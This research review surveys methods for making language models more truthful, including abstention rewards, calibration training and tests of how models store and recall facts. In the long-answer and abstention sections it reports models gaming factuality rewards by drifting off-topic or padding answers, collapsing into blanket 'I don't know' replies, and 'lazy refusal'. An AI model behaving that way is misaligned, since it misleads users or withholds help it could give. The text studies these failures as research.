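Post-training changed how truthfully models answered before anyone used it to penalise false answers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that post-training with human feedback improved GPT-4's results on measures of factuality. But the model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this training, so the training seems to have changed how the model used its knowledge more than how much it knew. The training also worsened the model's calibration.

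*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) trained small Llama models to be more truthful. The models wrote several biographies or medical answers for each prompt. Human checking was too expensive, since professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes for one short biography, so the researchers scored the answers automatically. They then used DPO to train the models to favour the answer scored as more truthful in each pair.

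The experiments used two kinds of score. One was the share of a passage's individual claims that Wikipedia supported. The other used no outside source and measured a model's confidence instead. For the claim "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello", the model was asked "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" 20 times, and the score was the share of responses that gave the most common answer. This second score can't catch a falsehood that the model has learned well, because the model will repeat it consistently.

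The models' error rate (the share of claims that were wrong) was 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in medical answers than that of Llama-2-chat, a similar model trained on ordinary human preferences. Models trained on the Wikipedia score made more correct claims and fewer wrong ones on both tasks than they had before factuality training. Training on the confidence score fell just short of this result. The tests used 59 people and 50 medical conditions that were not in the training set, but all had Wikipedia pages and the tasks were the same as in training.

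In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary post-training often made models state more falsehoods. They traced part of the problem to training on facts or texts unfamiliar to the model, as Gekhman and colleagues did in the same month. They then considered factuality when choosing example answers and when ranking pairs of answers, which made the model's answers more factual without making it worse at following instructions.

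### Long answers can become safer without becoming better

A model writing a long answer can avoid errors by saying less, and it can also pad the answer with true but irrelevant statements. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) ran into both problems in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to think before writing long factual answers without search.

The researchers tried this because models trained to think before answering had become better at maths and code but worse at this task. DeepSeek-R1's average precision, the share of its claims that a web search supported, was 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart that does not think first. The researchers suspect that the training had focused on logical problems and neglected facts.

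The judge was a sped-up version of VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and checks each against Google results. It took under five seconds per answer instead of about two minutes, which made it fast enough to use during training. The training combined up to three rewards: one for precision, one for the number of supported claims, and one for an answer that a language model preferred to the original model's. The table gives averages over six test sets. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

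| What training rewarded | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

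The model rewarded for precision and detail had the highest precision, partly because its answers drifted off the subject. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early run replied that he was an immigration attorney, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding relevance mostly fixed this.

When training rewarded precision and relevance, unsupported claims fell by 11.3 per answer and supported claims rose by 5.5, so answers contained somewhat fewer claims overall. Training supplied no reference answers, so the additional correct claims probably came from facts the model had already stored. They may also have been easier, because the judge gives the same credit for "was a musician" as for an exact date of birth.

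Biographies, which leave less room to change the subject, also improved. Precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 10.3 to 14.8. More than half of the trained model's claims about people were still unsupported.

Fine-tuning on the most precise of ten sampled answers raised average precision to 55.9% but cut the number of supported claims to 17.5. The answers therefore improved partly by leaving out true statements.

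Later methods differ in what they reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards an answer for being true and for covering facts verifiably stored in the original model. It needs no web search during training. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) checks each sentence of a model's reasoning against evidence and rewards accurate steps as well as a correct final answer. This should make a model less likely to reach the right answer through false statements.

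### Short answers: errors became abstentions

Short questions make it easier to see whether training replaces false answers with right ones or with abstentions, because every response is right, wrong or an abstention. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models using GRPO with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. With these rewards, a model does better on average by answering than by abstaining only if its chance of being right is above 50%. They trained on one question set, CRAG, and tested on it and three others.

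They compared this with a reward for right answers only, with fine-tuning on the reference answers, and with R-Tuning. For R-Tuning, they asked the model each training question 256 times, and if it never answered correctly, they trained it to reply "I don't know". The table gives the closed-book averages for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
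| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 75% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

Models trained with R-Tuning and with the three-valued reward abstained almost equally often. R-Tuning removed 37% of the wrong answers and 38% of the right ones, about what would happen if the model withheld answers at random. The three-valued reward removed 61% of the wrong answers and only 3% of the right ones, because that model had learned to pick out the questions it was likely to get wrong.

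The share of right answers fell by about one percentage point, so there was no sign that the model had learned more facts. The whole decline in wrong answers became abstentions. Rewarding only right answers raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but it also eliminated abstention, and wrong answers rose by ten points.

The paper's best-known figure, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from a test in which the model received retrieved documents. Right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6% in that test, which accounts for about a third of the fall. The model could use the documents to answer more questions correctly, whereas without them it could improve mainly by declining to answer.

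All these figures are for a small model with many gaps in its knowledge. The benefit was smaller for a larger model. With documents supplied, wrong answers from a 32-billion-parameter model fell from 27.1% to 18.2%.

### The price of abstaining

A model that abstains will sometimes withhold an answer it would have got right. Rewarding only right answers pushes a model to answer everything, so comparing that reward with the three-valued one gives a rough measure of how many right answers are lost. Llama got 36.7% of questions right with the first reward and 31.0% with the three-valued reward, a loss of about one in six right answers. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 28.6% to 18.6%, a loss of about one in three. Some of the lost answers were lucky guesses rather than known facts, and a model following a 50% threshold should withhold those. Wei, Yang and colleagues did not measure how many known facts the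 models withheld.

How much to give up depends on the threshold. The team also varied the reward for abstaining, and the next table shows the results on CRAG with documents supplied. The implied threshold comes from the formula 2t − 1, and the last column shows the score for the same answers when each error loses 3 points.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Score with penalty of 3 |
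|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei, Yang and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward for abstaining works best and that a positive one encourages too much abstention. That conclusion follows from their measure, the net score, which favours a model trained to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. For a user who thinks an error is three times as bad as a right answer is good, the model trained with the positive reward is the best of the three. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the size of this reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. Moderate rewards cut false answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly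 in larger models.

Training that penalises errors can also produce a model that abstains on every question. *KARL* (2026) reports this with the same fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Early in training, many groups of sampled answers contain only errors and abstentions. Abstaining scores higher in these groups, so the model abstains more and more. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model cannot learn to answer again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) also addresses this kind of collapse.

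TruthRL's main runs used the same rewards without collapsing, so collapse must depend on other details, such as the questions, the starting model and the judge. One possible remedy is to tie the reward for abstaining to how well the model does on each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for models that can search, giving a smaller reward for refusing questions the model can often answer. Such models are prone to "lazy refusal" because declining takes less work than a search of several steps. In TruthRL, however, extra reward for abstaining on questions the model had never got right brought no improvement. The team had labelled those questions before training, and the labels went out of date as the model improved.

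### Errors by the judge

All these methods assume that the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones, and its mistakes matter more when the penalty is stricter. Suppose a judge marks one right answer in five as wrong. With a threshold of 0.75, answering then raises the model's expected score only if the model is more than 0.75/0.8, or about 94%, likely to be right. With a threshold of 0.9, answering never raises the expected score, because even an answer that is certainly right is marked right only 80% of the time. A judge that accepts some wrong answers instead encourages guessing.

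TruthRL also tested a simple rule-based check in place of the language model that judged answers during training. With the rule-based check, the model learned to abstain on about 96% of the CRAG questions and got almost none right. Such a check is likely to reject correct answers with unexpected wording, which would explain why abstaining earned more reward than answering. When three large language models judged TruthRL's finished model, they closely agreed, putting its rate of wrong answers between 18.2% and 20.2%. Models can make the same mistakes, however, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than checking by people.

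Chen and colleagues did not have people check the long answers, because that would have cost an estimated $4 per answer. They used different models to judge answers in training and in the final evaluation, which makes it less likely that the trained model had just learned the quirks of one judge. But both versions of VeriScore search the web in much the same way, and both count a true claim as unsupported if the search misses the evidence.

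Judges' mistakes also limit how strict a threshold developers can use. SimpleQA has an error rate of about 3%, and at that rate, a model facing a 99% threshold would always score better by not answering.

### Transfer to other topics

A developer can't train a model on every subject, so the model has to learn to abstain on subjects outside its training too. TruthRL provides fairly good evidence that this happens. After Llama was trained only on CRAG, its share of wrong answers on Natural Questions fell from 49.2% to 30.9%, while its share of right answers stayed at about 44%. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%. The model trained with R-Tuning instead abstained on 91.3% of the GSM8K problems and solved only 2.4%.

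Transfer was weaker on MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts. Wrong answers fell from 64.7% to 16.0% of questions, but the model answered only 8.2% correctly, so about two-thirds of the answers it still gave were wrong. If it had followed its 50% threshold, less than half would have been wrong. Even after training, the model answered these unfamiliar questions far too often.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether the effects of training on maths problems carry over to factual questions. They first showed that ordinary training on maths problems, which rewards only right answers, made models less likely to decline unanswerable ones. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of one set of unanswerable problems before training and 8% afterwards.

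They then had another model, o3-mini, make competition problems unsolvable, for instance by deleting a number the solution needed. They replaced 10% of the training problems with these and gave a point for answering "I don't know" to them. Every problem came with an instruction to give that reply if the model didn't know the answer. When tested on 1,032 factual questions that have no answer, such as where all aliens are located, Qwen2.5-7B declined 94% and Llama 3.1 8B declined 70%, compared with 1% for each after ordinary training.

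Maths accuracy mostly fell only slightly. Qwen2.5-7B scored 88% instead of 90% on GSM8K, though it dropped from 55% to 47% on a small set of harder competition problems. Its average accuracy was about 45% when half the training problems were unanswerable, compared with 55% when none were.

The jump from 1% to 94% is weaker evidence about factual recall than it appears, because the factual test contained only unanswerable questions. A model that declined every question would have scored 100%. Shi and colleagues did not test whether the models also began to decline questions they could have answered correctly. Unanswerable questions also differ from questions whose answers a model hasn't learned. A model can work out that a problem lacks a necessary number, but the wording of "When was Adam Kalai born?" doesn't show whether the answer was in its training text.

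On answerable problems, the reward also gave zero to both an error and an "I don't know", so the model could still gain by guessing. Some of the altered problems were still solvable. In a manual check of 300 samples from each of the two models considered for producing them, about 13% of o3-mini's problems were faulty, so training sometimes rewarded the model for declining a problem it could have solved.

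### Training a model to state its confidence

A model can also give its best answer and say how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method they call RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second part, known as the Brier score, penalises both confident errors and hesitant right answers. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward works out at

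p² − (q − p)²

The average score is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals p, the answer's real chance of being right. The model also does best by choosing the answer with the highest p. An answer that is 40% likely to be right scores 0.16 on average if the model states 40% confidence, and −0.09 if it states 90%.

If the reward used the logarithm of the confidence instead of a squared penalty, the model could gain by giving answers it knew to be false. The honest 40% answer would average −0.27, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would score 0. Damani and colleagues prove that any suitable scoring rule with a limited maximum penalty avoids this.

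Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions with eight paragraphs of text, often with some of the necessary evidence removed. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 63.0% accuracy and RLCR reached 62.1%. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, was 0.37 with ordinary training and 0.03 with RLCR. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced calibration error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from RLCR's reward.

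RLCR's improvement in calibration carried over only partly to six other sets of questions, which included closed-book facts, maths and science. Its calibration error on them was 0.21, well below the 0.46 for ordinary training and 0.40 for the original model, but its stated confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

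RLCR made false answers only slightly rarer. The model still answered every question, and its accuracy on the other six sets was 56.2%, compared with 53.9% for ordinary training. RLCR also added a confidence score, which a developer could use to hold back doubtful answers. But when one right answer and one wrong answer from these sets were compared, the right one had the higher score only about 68% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A strict cut-off would therefore remove many right answers along with the wrong ones.

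### Whether tests must change as well

Developers choose which model to release partly by comparing test scores, so a training method that lowers those scores will be hard to adopt. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scored answers on a scale but might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

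Grading on accuracy alone would favour the less truthful model in the TruthRL experiment. The version of Llama rewarded only for right answers is more accurate, but its net score is −26.7, compared with 10.5 for the version trained with the three-valued reward.

Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more tests for hallucination won't be enough, because results on the many other tests will outweigh them. They want the main tests to penalise errors and to state the confidence threshold in each question's instructions. Several national exams, such as India's JEE, have long penalised wrong answers, and candidates know the rules in advance. If the threshold is hidden, the heavier the penalty, the more a model has to abstain to score best. If the threshold is stated, one model can do well at every threshold by abstaining more as it rises. A tester could check whether a model does this by comparing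 its accuracy and errors at several thresholds.

In a talk about the paper by Kalai and colleagues, co-author Santosh Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. That is true if there is no limit on how often the model may abstain. Experiments so far are far from achieving this with a useful model. After Llama had learned to abstain on nearly half the questions, 40% of the answers it still gave were wrong.

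New tests would also not be enough on their own. Penalising false answers in a test changes a model only if developers train for it, and stating a confidence threshold in the instructions helps only if the model can judge how likely its answer is to be correct. But better tests would at least stop counting it as a failure when a model admits it doesn't know, and they are far easier to introduce than a new way of training.

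### Whether people would accept the abstentions

One argument against frequent abstention is that users can see that "I don't know" is unhelpful but may mistake a plausible false answer for a good one. If one company's assistant declines half of all difficult questions and a rival's answers them all, some users will prefer the rival, whose developer will then have little reason to copy the more cautious model. People who intend to check the answer anyway may also have good reason to want a guess, because a correct one may save them an hour and they can rule out a wrong one with a quick search.

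None of these experiments measured how people react to a model that abstains more. The closest evidence is from Chen and colleagues, whose DPO-trained model had a precision of 67.8%, compared with 45.0% for the original, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. The judge was a model rather than a customer, and the answers may have been worse in other ways, but the result shows that better factuality doesn't always bring higher preference scores.

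Abstaining is still worthwhile for most purposes, judging by the numbers from TruthRL. Llama trained with the three-valued reward gave 5.7 fewer right answers and 42.8 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than Llama trained only on right answers. It is the better choice if a wrong answer does at least 13% as much harm as a right one does good. R-Tuning is harder to justify. Compared with no training, it gave 12.2 fewer right answers and 19.6 fewer wrong ones, so it is worth using only if a wrong answer does at least 62% as much harm as a right one does good.

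Those questions were difficult for an 8-billion-parameter model. A model with more facts stored in its weights would abstain less often at the same threshold, so adding facts and training for abstention work well together. A model with a search tool could look up the answer instead of abstaining.

Developers could reduce the conflict further by letting users choose the threshold, as in *TIAR*'s method, or by showing the model's confidence with each answer. A model might also give only the part of an answer it is sure of. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a birthday "sometime in autumn", which is more useful than "I don't know" and less likely to be wrong than a guess of 30 September. A test that accepts only an exact date would give that answer no credit.

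## Behavioural tests of facts that are stored but not recalled

A model trained to abstain will sometimes answer "I don't know" when the fact is in its weights. Tests that compare models' answers under different conditions suggest that models often fail to recall facts they have stored. The strongest models have stored nearly all the facts tested from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, but when they answer without thinking, they fail to reliably recall between a quarter and a third of them. Thinking and reinforcement learning each help models recall some of these facts. But the models seem never to have stored many obscure and specialist facts.

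### Separate tests for storing and knowing

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. They put every question to 13 models from Google and OpenAI eight times, with and without thinking. This produced more than 4 million answers, which an automatic grader marked. A model passes a question if it gives more right answers than wrong ones.

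Two of the ten questions test whether the model has encoded the fact. For example, to test the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, one question gives the model the article's text up to the club's name and has the model continue it. The other gives the same text, followed by a question asking for the name. A model that passes either test counts as having encoded the fact. Models answer both without thinking first, so that they have less opportunity to work out the answer from other facts.

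Four questions test the model's knowledge of the fact, this time without the article. Two ask in different words where Oasis played its first gig, and two ask which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The model has to pass all four. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each fact falls into one of five profiles based on the results. The table shows the share of facts in each profile for five of the models.

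| Profile | What the model can do | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Completes the article and answers the questions without thinking | 72% | 62% | 66% | 36% | 1% |
| Recall with thinking | Completes the article but needs thinking to answer the questions | 15% | 22% | 10% | 9% | under 1% |
| Recall failure | Completes the article but fails the questions even with thinking | 11% | 12% | 20% | 32% | 13% |
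| Inference without encoding | Can't complete the article but answers the questions with thinking | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Encoding failure | Can't do either | 2% | 4% | 4% | 23% | 85% |

GPT-5 had encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall about 34% of all the facts even though it had encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro about 26%. Thinking cut these figures to 12% and 11%. Across all the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the models could not recall without it, but less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This difference suggests that thinking mostly helps a model find an answer it has stored, rather than deduce one it hasn't.

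In the Gemma family, larger models stored more facts and directly recalled a larger share of the facts they had stored. As the models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, and the share of encoded facts that they directly recalled rose from about 6% to about 47%. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that making a model larger increases what it stores but does not necessarily improve its recall. Recall failures did rise, from 13% to 32%, but the larger models also had far more stored facts that they could fail to recall.

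### Rarely read articles

Facts from unpopular articles are harder to recall even when a model has stored them. Calderon and colleagues compared the fifth of facts whose articles had the fewest page views with the fifth whose articles had the most. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the unpopular facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63% of the unpopular ones and 85% of the popular ones. Thinking raised these shares to about 83% and 96%.

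Earlier work, such as Kandpal and colleagues' study of trivia questions, showed that models often get rare facts wrong, but could not show whether the facts were missing or merely hard to recall. When frontier models get facts from Wikipedia wrong, the facts seem mostly to be stored but hard to recall. In the smallest models, many of the unpopular facts were missing.

### The reversal curse

Models also often fail when a question reverses the order in which they learned a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each statement appeared in 30 wordings, always with the description before the name. The model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description.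 When it had learned facts with the name first and was then asked for the name, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Models easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt.

The researchers found a similar imbalance in real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This was a less direct test, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4's training text contained, and its post-training may have discouraged it from identifying private individuals. Llama models without such post-training showed the same pattern.

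The gap between direct and reversed questions is now much smaller for facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded and the reversed questions for 74%. With thinking, the gap shrank from nine percentage points to two. The gap is probably smaller now partly because large training sets state many facts in both orders. In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions.

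Developers can also get this effect by changing the training. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text and on the same text in reverse order, with names kept intact. The models did far better on reversed questions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed only the fine-tuning data and raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success on reversal tasks from nearly zero to 50%.

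Researchers disagree about whether reversal failures are failures of recall. Calderon and colleagues argue that they are, because reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed ones. They reason that if the link from the club to the band were missing, the model should not recognise the right band either.

But a multiple-choice question supplies the candidates. A model given the names of four bands could check where each one played its first gig, which requires only the direct fact. Thinking could help in the same way, by producing a list of bands to check. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, give another reason to doubt that reversed facts are stored but not recalled. They studied training methods that overcome the reversal curse and found little sign that the models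 had formed a single record of each fact that worked in both directions. The models' internal activity looked more as if each direction was stored separately. If large commercial models work the same way, some reversed facts are missing from the weights, and adding training text in the other order would address the problem more directly than improving recall.

### How the definitions affect the gap

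Part of the gap between the share of facts encoded and the share known comes from how Calderon and colleagues define the two terms. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four tests for knowing. Suppose a model passed each test 95% of the time and the results were independent. It would count as having encoded 99.75% of the facts but as knowing only 81%. Real results are not independent, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it still inflates the gap.

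Reversed questions account for much of the recall failure. GPT-5 met the strict definition of knowing for about 65% of the facts it had encoded, but passed both direct questions for 83%. Someone who only asks direct questions, such as where Oasis first played, would therefore see about half as many recall failures as the 65% figure implies. Wording matters much less. The researchers made 104 comparisons between questions close to the article's phrasing and more conversational versions, and found no significant differences.

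The encoding test might also overcount stored facts, because the passage before the missing name, typically about 100 words long, may narrow down the answer. The researchers used a model to select the facts and told it to avoid any that were easy to guess, but a strong model can still guess some of those selected. Testing models on articles about events after their training ended would show how often they can complete such passages without having stored the fact.

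Even a fact that legitimately passes the encoding test may be of little use. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could complete the fixed biographies they had trained on but answered few questions about them, even after further training on similar questions. WikiProfile would class such facts as encoded, although the remedy was more varied pretraining text. A high encoding score therefore doesn't guarantee that post-training can make the facts recallable. In the best models, thinking recovers roughly half of the facts that are encoded but not otherwise recalled, so many of these must be linked to something that the question or the model's own text can bring up.

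### Obscure and specialist facts

Calderon and colleagues found that models store nearly all the facts they were tested on, but the researchers had deliberately chosen facts that models had probably encoded. They used Wikipedia, which developers are likely to prioritise in pretraining, and took facts from the summaries at the top of articles, where the most prominent facts appear. They also dropped any fact for which a web search did not lead to one clear answer. Even the least-viewed fifth of the facts were considered worth including in an encyclopedia. The researchers acknowledge that the results may not hold for other sources.

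Tests of more obscure facts give much lower scores. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* sorts 1,400 questions into seven tiers of difficulty, using six reference models of increasing ability. The hardest tier contains questions that even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest reference model, could not answer. Some ask for the research field of a computer scientist whose work has only 10 to 50 citations, and for a paper, colleague or institution connected with that person. GPT-5.5 scored 67% on the second-hardest tier, but the leading models scored only about 22–28% on the hardest, and some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

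The hardest questions were included because a strong model failed them, so low scores on them partly reflect how they were selected and can't be used to estimate what share of all obscure facts models lack. The test also doesn't separately measure whether a fact is encoded. But thinking helped most on questions of medium difficulty and made no difference on the hardest tier. In WikiProfile, thinking recovered many encoded facts but few that weren't encoded, so the lack of improvement on the hardest tier suggests that most of those facts are missing from the weights.

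Model size still matters a great deal for such facts. Across 93 open models, a tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of about 16 percentage points in overall accuracy. Among models of the same size, those released later did no better over almost three years, so developers' efforts to improve post-training in that time did not noticeably help models answer more of these questions.

Specialist literature shows a similar dependence on size and also on how much text exists about a subject. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from fields with millions of publications to niches with fewer than 50. An automatic checker compared each reference's title, authors, year and other details with databases. For 16 models with known sizes, the average quality of the references roughly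 followed

quality = σ(α × log P + β × log S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The formula accounted for 60% of the variation. In the middle of the curve, a Llama model ten times as large scored about 0.22 higher, while ten times as many publications added about 0.08. A model would therefore have to be roughly ten times larger to do as well on a topic with a thousandth as much literature.

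The test was hard because the prompt required ten references and allowed no comments, which encouraged a model that could recall only three to invent the other seven. But it was also lenient, because each model could choose the papers it recalled best.

Smith and colleagues suggest that facts interfere with each other because a model has to fit more of them into its internal space than the space has dimensions. In this account, a model recalls a fact only if the fact's signal is stronger than the interference. Frequent mention strengthens the signal, and larger models have less interference. The researchers' data fit this explanation but do not prove it. If it is right, storage is a matter of degree and not sharply separate from recall. A weakly stored fact might then be recalled when the prompt contains the surrounding article but not when it contains only a short question.

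### Why thinking helps

It is less obvious why thinking would help a model recall where a band first played than why it helps with a maths problem. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated this with three models whose thinking can be switched on or off without changing their stored knowledge. They sampled up to 100 answers per question, using the SimpleQA Verified dataset and 1,000 simple questions from EntityQuestions.

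Thinking raised the share of questions that a model got right at least once, whatever the number of attempts. With many attempts, it nearly doubled that share for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. The benefit was no greater on questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps, so breaking a question into parts can't be the main explanation.

Getting one right answer in 100 attempts is weak evidence of knowledge. A model that picked at random from 50 plausible years would get at least one right answer 87% of the time. Calderon and colleagues provide better evidence that thinking does more than widen the range of guesses. In most of the models trained to think, it also made right answers more consistent, which more varied guessing would not do. Prompting the Gemma models to think step by step made them more likely to be right at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to be right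 nearly every time. The gain in consistency may therefore depend on training a model to think.

Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking helps partly by giving the model more computation before it answers. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the words "Let me think.", repeated until the text was as long as the original. With this filler, accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length of the text mattered. On SimpleQA Verified, adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

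The content of the thinking helps too. The researchers extracted the facts that the model mentioned while thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as context with thinking switched off. This worked better than filler of the same length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model without thinking wrongly answered Jitari Malla. Given the first nine kings from its own earlier thinking, it correctly named Birendra. Given filler text, it named the seventh king.

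In a later experiment, the model averaged 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions with ordinary thinking. If those figures are comparable with the earlier ones, meaningless filler provided most of the improvement on a single attempt. The content of the thinking seems to matter more when the model has many attempts.

### When thinking introduces errors

The facts a model recalls while thinking can be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check each one. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the thinking were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

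Much of this difference could arise because hard questions lead to errors in both the thinking and the answer. The researchers therefore also compared attempts at the same question, and found that those containing false facts still did worse. Their evidence is a fitted line with a slope of about 0.85, where 1 would mean no effect. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some questions had as few as ten attempts of each kind, and random variation in such small samples also flattens the line.

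Selecting attempts in which the model recalled only correct facts would have raised average accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. In practice, this would require checking the facts with a search engine, which a developer could instead use to look up the answer. The checks might be more useful in training, to determine which thinking to reward.

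Thinking does not help every model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compared 30 models with and without thinking. Thinking raised accuracy in 18 of them, by as much as 17 percentage points, but the average change was 2.3 points, and one model lost 11. The losses seem to come largely from models that decline to answer more often when they think. The benchmark gives no credit for declining, so some of these models may have become more reliable even though their scores fell.

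Thinking also takes time and computing power, which a developer may not want to spend on every simple question. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that models don't think as well as they could about factual questions. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised accuracy on these questions by an average of 0.8 percentage points in models that were already thinking, but mostly did not help with maths.

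They then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, by rewarding correct answers to trivia questions. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. On SimpleQA it rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. The model's thinking became only slightly longer and often reached the right answer sooner.

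### Rewarding correct recall without thinking

*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training can improve recall directly, without the model having to think before it answers. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had to answer each question with a single short phrase. They were trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning as TruthRL, receiving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for any other response.

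They also made sure the models could not learn the test answers from the training questions. For each test question, they searched for similar training questions and had a language model judge whether any asked for the same fact. If one did, they removed the test question. Any improvement on the remaining questions had to come from facts the models had already stored, or from better answering in general.

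The table compares this with other training methods on Natural Questions. Rejection fine-tuning repeatedly trains the model on its own correct answers, and DPO trains it to prefer the reference answer to a common wrong answer.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 22.8% | 21.4% |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 29.5% | 25.4% | 23.7% |
| DPO | 30.5% | 23.1% | 22.9% |
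| Rejection fine-tuning | 36.7% | 25.3% | 27.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.4% | 36.9% | 34.1% |

Reinforcement learning was also the best method for all three models on TriviaQA and on PopQA, which includes many little-known subjects. Prompting the model to think helped inconsistently, and taking the most common of 32 answers from the model before reinforcement learning hardly helped. Larger models benefited from reinforcement learning too, with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 going from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions.

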